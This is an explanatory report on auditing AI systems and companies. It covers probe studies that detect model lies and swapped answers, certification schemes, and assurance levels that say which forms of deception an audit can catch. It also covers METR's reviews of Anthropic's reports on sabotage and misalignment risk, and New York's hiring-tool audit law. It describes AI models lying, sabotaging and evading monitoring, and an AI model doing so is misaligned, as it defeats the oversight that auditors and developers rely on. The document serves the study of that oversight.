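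At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answer. At the next, it also saw the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Above that, it saw activations, the numbers that a model computes in its hidden layers on the way from input to output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of access, data and probe size 64 times, with different random draws, on three tasks:

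- Estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, on synthetic data and gave them gaps of different sizes. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries.
- Catching a developer that answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. The substitute was a similar case that the model had classified the opposite way. This task used 1,500 small classifiers.
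- Detecting lies by four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, after a system prompt had told them to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model under orders to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe never saw the system prompt.

Goyal and colleagues scored the fairness probes by average error, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. They scored the other probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie (or swapped answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

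| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.19 from lowest to highest level | Rises up to about 100 queries per model, then levels off | Rarely changes |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 |

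The fairness result makes sense because the model's answers already contain what the auditor wants to know, but the auditor needs enough of them. If a model approves about half of each group, an auditor who sends 100 queries, split evenly between the groups, gets a standard error of about 10 percentage points on the gap in approval rates. The auditor couldn't reliably tell a five-point gap from no gap. With 10,000 queries, the standard error falls to about one point. An outsider allowed enough queries could therefore do this kind of audit without seeing inside the model, provided that the answers come from the right version.

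Outside access fails when the auditor can't trust the answers. Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 on the swapped-answer task, however much data and computing power they had, because a substituted "yes" looks like any other "yes". Activations are harder to fake because they have to fit the query. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added up to 0.05 to the score even when the probes already had the later layers. The average score at full access was still only about 0.69, although that average includes probes with very little data. An auditor who sends queries to a developer and gets back a spreadsheet of answers would need some other proof that the right model produced them.

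In detecting lies, more data nearly made up for less access. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. A company could therefore share only the layer nearest the output, keep the rest of its model's internals private, and lose little of the audit's value. But access helped more with some models than others. From the text of the replies alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore require too little access for Mistral.

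The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on new ones, which included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, where a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores for the Llama and Mistral models were near 0.5. More data often made the results on new kinds slightly worse, plausibly because the probes fit their training examples too closely. An auditor could truthfully report a score of 0.99 for a lie detector and still badly mislead readers about how well it would work on a model that lies for its own reasons.

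Real auditors shouldn't expect the same numbers. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the researchers trained the fairness probes on 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, which no auditor would have. Their contour charts plot the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. But better methods might get more from the same resources. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to weights or training data, so their results don't cover the fine-tuning that testers use to look for a worst case. The study's most useful lesson is that a contract or a law should set access, data and computing power together for each question. Goyal and colleagues complain that METR's investigators couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and more computing power wouldn't have fixed that.

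### The case for the assembled system

None of these tests covers what happens to a model's answer after the model produces it. In the hiring example, an auditor with complete access to the model would still miss the effect of the employer's pass mark.

Davis and colleagues make the wider case with an example from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to incident analyses they cite, Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Aerospace regulators require audits of how parts work together, and they expect evidence from the level at which a failure can arise. If a failure can arise from the way the software, a sensor and the pilot interact, they won't accept a test of the software alone.

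AI products can also fail where one part depends on another. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. A test of Claude couldn't have revealed that risk, because it came from the product's dependence on a supplier and not from a fault in the model.

To find out how AI auditors deal with such joints, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that proposed, carried out or reviewed an audit looking beyond the model. The 58 examine three sites where something can go wrong:

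- Between components of one AI system. An auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model with formatting errors that change its output. These audits are mostly technical, and developers often take part because they can get at the parts.
- Between one AI system and its surroundings. An auditor might study how doctors use a hospital's diagnostic tool when they decide which patients to see first. This calls for domain experts and the people who use the tool, and for methods such as surveys, scenario tests and observation at work.
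- Between two or more AI systems. A commercial language model might summarise patient records, and a second model might use the summaries to predict a patient's risk. The auditor has to follow an error from one company's product into another's.

The last site matters most for products built on general-purpose models, but Davis and colleagues found the least help there. Fewer than 30% of the documents cover general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Those that do tend to treat the model and the finished product separately, and the supplier and the product maker rarely work together on a complete trace between the model and the product.

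Some auditors say they have examined a system when they have examined a model. Davis and colleagues give the example of DeGrave and colleagues (2025), who set out to audit AI systems that classify skin lesions as melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that it flags. Sensitivity on a set of test images doesn't show whether hospital staff will take usable photographs or what a dermatologist will do when the software disagrees. Drawing conclusions about a whole system from an examination of one part is an abstraction error. However, the title of DeGrave and colleagues' paper describes a narrower audit, of the "inference processes" of image classifiers, and a reader who took it literally could correctly conclude that the audit covered only the model.

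Even these 58 documents on system audits most often examined technical performance (69%), usually the model's. Only six looked at compatibility between parts, and only four at oversight, meaning who has the authority to overrule or stop the system. About two-thirds propose an approach rather than apply an existing one. Nearly three-quarters rely on auditing from inside the organisation, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to formal audit. The case for assessing the assembled system is therefore stronger than the methods now available. Their search ended before many of the current commercial schemes for AI agents appeared, so their review probably understates what auditors do today.

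### Where the 57% figure comes from

Davis and colleagues also write that "over 57.3%" of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. They cite a paper that Davis and Moon co-wrote with Rismani and others. It collected 791 measures of fairness, transparency, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023. Of those measures, 453 assess the model, which is 57.3%, not more.

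The 3% figure also matches Rismani and colleagues' breakdown by type of harm, in which 10.7% of the 205 measures related to harm to society at large assess the full system. That is 22 measures, or 2.8% of all 791. Fifteen of the 22 concern sustainability, such as a system's total energy consumption, so only about seven of the 791 seem to assess a whole system for anything else. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full collection as a spreadsheet, so other researchers can check the count.

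A measure can count towards more than one component, so the two percentages are not shares of a single total. Of the measures, 42.6% assess the output, 16.2% the data, and 25.4% the interaction between users and the output. A quarter therefore assess what happens when people use the system, even though very few cover the system as a whole. The figures describe what researchers had proposed in papers by 2023, mostly for systems with one specific purpose, and not what auditors do. They do support the narrower claim that an auditor who looks for a ready-made measure will find hundreds for models and very few for whole systems. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced.

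### What a certificate for an AI agent covers

Companies that buy AI agents want information about the specific product, and a commercial market has developed to provide it. The best-known scheme is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

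AIUC-1 certifies a product or a particular use of one. Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes it as an assessment of specific agent deployments. Sigman works for Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, so he has an interest in its success, but others describe the scope similarly. Sensiba, another auditor, begins by defining the product or agent under assessment. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, which sells a customer service agent, refers to a "specific AI system or product scope".

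Auditors review company policies along with the production code, configuration and logs. The agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate, according to Sensiba. The certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months. Although auditors review the company's policies, the certificate doesn't certify its management of AI in general. ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, covers that but doesn't test how any particular agent behaves.

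| Scheme | What the certificate is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | A company's management of AI | Whether a given agent behaves well |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent, with its controls | The vendor's other agents, and the underlying model in other products |

A vendor with five agents could certify one and advertise the certificate on its home page. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. The vendor also has discretion over which tools, data flows and setting are in scope. Sigman says that companies with several agents typically start with the ones that carry the highest risk. That would be sensible, but a vendor that wants a certificate quickly has a reason to start with the agent that is easiest to certify.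 Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to distrust a report that refers only to "the agent". Buyers should ask the same questions if they find the certificate in the registry of security assurances run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lets vendors add it to their entries.

AIUC's many roles could also affect how strictly anyone polices the scope. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Sigman, its team also helps clients fix gaps before the tests. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit rating agencies before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they insured bad agents. That incentive should make AIUC careful about failures that lead to claims, but it does less for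 people who are harmed and have no claim on the policy.

Changes to the underlying model are harder to deal with. Most vendors don't train the model inside their agent, and its developer may alter or withdraw it. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agreed with the Board's account of the risks, which includes dependence on shared providers and unexpected changes by them. With technical tests every three months, an agent could run on an altered model for most of a quarter before anyone tested the combination again. A buyer can shorten that gap by requiring the vendor to report every model change and repeat the relevant tests before the new version goes live.

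## When is the developer itself the subject?

A vendor that promises to report every model change depends on the developer to disclose each one. The developer also decides when to change the model, how much to test it first and who can stop the release. An auditor who wants to know whether the developer will handle the next change well has to look at its records and talk to its staff as well as test its models.

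Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that the company as a whole is the most important level of analysis for frontier companies, meaning those whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. An audit may still concentrate on one model, but they want the auditor to state its conclusion in relation to the whole company. One of their reasons is that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The developer's own staff may run an unreleased model with wide permissions, or a thief may steal it, and an auditor who looked only at released products would never examine that model.

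In a June progress report, METR (2026) similarly describes periodic assessment of a company's risks as more promising than assessment of a single model at release. Its pilot risk assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents might act against their developers' intentions, a question that no test of a public chatbot could answer.

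Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems, which in the hiring example excludes the employer and probably the vendor. They also concentrate on models whose weights the developer keeps private. They accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, but they don't show that an auditor should examine a whole hospital to find out whether it uses a diagnostic tool well.

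### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An abstraction error can start from an accurate finding. Brundage and colleagues describe at least four ways an auditor can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company's risks.

"Portfolio blindness" is the mistake of treating a developer's most visible or best-behaved system as typical of the rest. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows how the mistake could happen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but left its human feedback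 platforms uncovered until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms during the gap. An auditor who tested only the public product in those eleven months could have reported accurately on its filters, but the result would not have applied to Anthropic as a whole.

Configuration drift happens when the company changes the settings around a model after the audit, or when the auditor tested settings that customers never had. Suppose an auditor sends 100 harmful requests to a product and its filter blocks 95. A month later the company relaxes the filter because customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. The checkpoint is the same, but 30 of the harmful requests now get through instead of 5. Drift can also happen when a company enables a new tool or sends some users to a different model at certain times of day.

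Parts that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system, as in CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat yet help with it in another, or when software chains many of its actions together over a long task. Conversely, strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies at low risk, so an auditor who judged the product unsafe based on the model's scores would be too harsh.

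The fourth mistake concerns security boundaries. A company may protect its public interface with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its training systems or stored model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they think there are probably other cases the public doesn't know about. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

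Brundage and colleagues say that these errors are not rare. They support this mainly by describing how AI companies work rather than by counting audits that went wrong, so it is uncertain how often the errors happen. The mechanisms are still plausible, and the feedback platforms show that one of them can last for most of a year at a company that publishes long reports about its own risks.

### Models, hardware and governance

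To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine a company from three perspectives. The first covers models and systems (including unreleased ones), the filters and instructions around them, and security features such as user authentication.

The second is how much computing hardware the company has, how well it protects that hardware and what it uses it for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, but its account of training, research and customer use covers only 80,000. The rest might be idle, the bookkeeping might be poor, or the company might be training a model it hasn't mentioned. The auditor can't tell which from the total, but can ask the company about the gap. This accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to take the company's figures largely on trust.

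The third lens, governance, covers who decides on training and release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Brundage and colleagues value it partly because it helps auditors interpret the other evidence. If a safety team writes its test reports under pressure to meet a launch date, an auditor has reason to rerun more of the tests.

### What an auditor can conclude at each level

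Few auditors could examine all of this thoroughly, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
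| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
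| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
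| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and they give one rough figure for the top two levels together.

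The levels differ most in what the auditor assumes. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence, checks that the model under test is the one customers get, and repeats some of the company's tests, but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the team. At AAL-3 the auditor drops most of those assumptions, but the audit still depends on working monitoring equipment and at least one honest, competent auditor. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow from the verification of arms treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

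The sample conclusions are broader at higher levels. After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. An AAL-3 auditor might confirm that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who believed the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat.

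*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of that year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become practical during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. It also acknowledges that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

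A drawback of the scale is that it ties confidence to breadth. An AAL-1 auditor looks at one system, while an AAL-3 auditor can look at everything. But a client may want near-certainty about one narrow fact, or a quick opinion on a company-wide question. METR's work for the public on Anthropic's risk reports has included the latter.

### METR and Anthropic's written argument

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is acceptably low, and METR has reviewed several. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let it interview staff. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, count this review among the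 first AAL-1 audits.

Later reviews led to revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised draft from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it issued an updated review to account for planned changes. METR was judging whether Anthropic's reasons were good enough, so the conclusion might still have been true.

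Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did the same for part of the company's August report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the section as an argument from eight numbered claims:

- Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
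- Claims 2 to 4 concern misalignment itself. Anthropic rates the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about as low, and calls severe misalignment that it hasn't noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, very unlikely.
- Claims 5 and 6 are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this "likely" for some kinds of misalignment and only "somewhat likely" for the general, unnoticed kind.
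- Claims 7 and 8 are that the company has considered enough threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, after calling it very low in February. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after the company commented but did not change the review's conclusions.

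METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. Its main reason, which corresponds most closely to Claim 1, was that the models' capabilities were limited. It relied much less on the company's alignment training or safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

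This kind of agreement doesn't last long. If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking a company's models safe, that reason weakens with every more capable model, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. To take an invented example, suppose a method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 50% confident that the risk was low should be only about 54% confident after a "low" result. METR could therefore agree with a conclusion and still think poorly of the evidence.

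In the IAASB's terms, the review resembled an attestation engagement, because Anthropic assessed the risk and METR checked its assessment. METR could conclude that the argument was weak in places, but not, from the document alone, that the company's monitoring worked as described, since it didn't test the monitoring or question the staff who run it. This reliance on the document also makes the review hard to place among the AALs. Its subject was wider than a single system, but METR had less evidence than an AAL-1 auditor, who would at least query the models.

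In November, after examining the company much more closely, METR published its views on a different section of the same report, about AI that automates AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying its research speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on that work, which included a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to prompt action before the danger arrives.

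METR has also tested a narrower subject at OpenAI, the system that the company used in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access for the test.

### What an ISO certificate is about

Many more companies will encounter organisation-level auditing through ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, than through METR. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both an employer that uses a CV-screening tool and the company that trained the model could seek a certificate.

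The organisation must define and document the scope of its management system, considering its circumstances, its role in relation to AI systems and the expectations of people with an interest in its work. It assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to address them and compares its choices with a reference list of 38 controls. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which must justify both the controls it included and those it left out.

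An outside certification body then audits the management system. Auditors first check whether the documents are in order and the organisation is ready, then look for evidence that people follow the system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements the general rules for bodies that certify management systems with AI-specific ones, such as what their auditors must know. The client chooses the scope, but the certification body can object if it is misleading.

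For example, a developer with a research laboratory and three products might limit its scope statement to "the development and support of the customer service assistant at the Dublin office". The auditor could thoroughly examine the Dublin office and properly issue a certificate, but it would give no information about the other two products or the laboratory's models. A buyer who hears only that the developer is "ISO 42001 certified" should therefore ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability.

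Even a certificate that covers the whole company doesn't certify any of its products. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems affect people, but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list dangerous tasks that a model must be unable to do. Two certified companies could tolerate very different levels of risk, provided each had a process for setting its level and followed it. The general rules for certification bodies also prohibit clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in a way that implies the product itself is certified.

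Before METR's 2026 work, there was little evidence of outside checks on how frontier companies govern themselves. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe existing assurance as evaluations of particular models plus security certificates, with almost nothing on company-wide controls or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

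### Is a whole company too much to audit?

Several million dollars a year is very little for a leading AI company, though it is a lot for an assessor. The fund Koivula and Tlaie propose would collect enough from each top developer to cover even an AAL-3 audit, on the estimates above. Auditing the company may not cost much more than auditing its models one at a time. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days, the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, releases about 3.3 a year. Auditing all of them at AAL-1 would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as one AAL-2 audit that also looked at how the company makes decisions.

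Staff time may be harder to find than money. Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels for companies that want to audit themselves. They rate model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Governance audits are the cheapest and last longest. Auditing at all three levels costs the most in total, but some of the evidence can serve more than one purpose. Companies that agree to be open still carry a burden, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that careful developers could fall behind if their rivals refuse to do the same. They propose wide participation, which developers cannot bring about by themselves.

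Confidentiality causes more trouble, because an auditor who sees the whole company sees its most valuable secrets. If several developers hire the same auditor, each may also worry that the auditor will pass its secrets to the others. Brundage and colleagues point to methods from company mergers, where a small "clean team" sees sensitive papers but takes no part in decisions that might exploit them. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. Engineers have tested software that would let an auditor and a developer run evaluations without exposing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems.

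These methods keep a careless auditor from leaking the company's secrets, but they don't help readers who want to see the evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks.

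That is a serious argument, and one that a company could use to hide almost anything about its research. METR secured the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted material and whether that material mattered to the findings. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. The redactions matter more than usual here because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reports that the selective release frustrated critics who already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator. That would help most where the regulator has staff who can read it critically.

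A company could also pass a governance audit and keep releasing dangerous models. An auditor may confirm that staff completed a release checklist that was too weak to stop a dangerous release. Governance audits are cheap and durable partly because they don't examine the technology, which limits what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can offer. Brundage and colleagues reply that a company audit should include the models. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and tries to break its safeguards, which should reveal bad results from a good procedure in at least some of the areas examined. This answers the objection for anything an auditor can measure, but where nobody has a good test, as with some forms of misalignment, the auditor can assess only the procedure.

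Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for "verifying" and "auditing". She works at METR but was giving her own views. She writes that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, only a disaster could contradict an auditor's claim that a developer is "safe".

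One remedy is to divide the verdict into claims that could turn out to be false, as Anthropic did with its eight, which helps METR say which parts of the argument persuade it and which don't. But the claims can still be worded too loosely. Anthropic describes the general, unnoticed kind of misalignment as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these terms to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another takes them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, nine times as much. Unless a company and its auditor agree on numbers, or on an observation that would make them withdraw the claim, both readers could think the same audit supports them.

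## When is the deployer the subject?

Even a thorough audit of a developer can't cover what its customers do with the product. In the hiring example, to learn how the employer's pass mark and its recruiters' overrides affect applicants, an auditor has to examine the employer, or at least its records.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to require such audits. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit may cover the tool's use across many employers, so an employer can comply fully without anyone publishing a figure for its own applicants.

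### Which employers the law covers

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on these tools, makes the employer alone responsible for having the tool audited. The vendor that built the tool may commission an independent audit but doesn't have to. Lawmakers originally meant to cover vendors too, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024). *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study by Lara Groves and colleagues, reports that lawmakers dropped the idea mainly because few vendors are based in the city. Employment law also tends to focus on hiring outcomes, which employers control.

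The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets this test in any of three ways:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

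Suppose a bank and a retailer buy the same tool. The bank weights the tool's score at 40% and experience and a writing test at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The retailer weights the score at 30% and the others at 35% each, so it doesn't need one unless someone uses the score to overrule the other two. Groves and colleagues point out that "assisting" describes how people in an organisation work, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

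Stated weights can also misrepresent how much the score matters. If nearly all the retailer's applicants have similar experience and marks on the writing test, the tool's score will decide most of the ranking despite its smaller weight. An auditor could detect this by recalculating past rankings without the score. But the employer decides whether the law applies before it hires an auditor, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises the rules for leaving that decision essentially to companies. Some auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a clearer definition, and those who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the loopholes.

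The law doesn't cover a tool that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. For applicants the law does cover, New York City's rules require the notice to explain how to request an alternative process "if available", but state that an employer need not offer one. Some summaries overstate this protection, such as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which describes a right to opt out of the tool.

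### Auditors between employer and vendor

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, when the law had just taken effect. Some auditors with published reports declined, and the large consulting firms weren't doing this work yet. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the problems auditors ran into but weak evidence of how common those problems are.

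The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor does. Groves and colleagues sort their services into four roles, which some interviewees combined:

- Preparing a company for an audit, for example by organising its data.
- Carrying out the audit and writing the report.
- Advising the company on how to reduce any bias.
- Certifying that someone else's audit followed a proper method.

Some interviewees thought that advising a client was compatible with auditing it. Others thought an auditor should give a verdict but no advice, and two rejected the title of auditor for themselves. The city's rules only partly resolve this disagreement. They disqualify anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve or license auditors. Interviewees reported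 that some employers had used their own staff as auditors, arguing that another department counted as independent, though the ban on employees seems to rule this out.

Getting data was harder than doing the arithmetic. The law requires the employer to have an audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law doesn't require the vendor to share them. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients had blocked access. Auditors often had to accept controlled access to a limited part of the data.

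Employers also caused difficulties. Some had collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. Others thought they must have sent the wrong file when the results looked bad. The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' demographics, but interviewees said the practice continued, often by guessing from names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split between men and women.

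The auditor also has a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The department does not specify what period or region the data must cover, though it says the audit should explain any limit. If an auditor used only last spring's applicants, for example, a reader could learn that from the explanation, but not what the result would have been with a full year's data.

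The benchmark can depend on a handful of people. Under the law, the auditor compares each group's selection rate with that of the group the tool selects at the highest rate. If four people from a small group apply and all four pass, their 100% becomes the benchmark and every other group's figure falls. The auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people in a sample of 150 are more than 2%.

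### How pooled data can hide an employer's result

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The city requires auditors to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it sets no pass mark.

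Suppose employers A and B use the same tool, and 200 men and 200 women apply to each.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 120 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 180 of 400 | 148 of 400 | 45% | 37% | 0.82 |

A's ratio is well below 0.8, and the difference at A is larger than chance would usually produce, with a z-score of about 2.3 against the conventional cut-off of 1.96. But the pooled ratio is 0.82, which is above the guideline, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that women did so much worse at A. If B had ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the pooled ratio would rise to 0.89 and obscure A's result even more.

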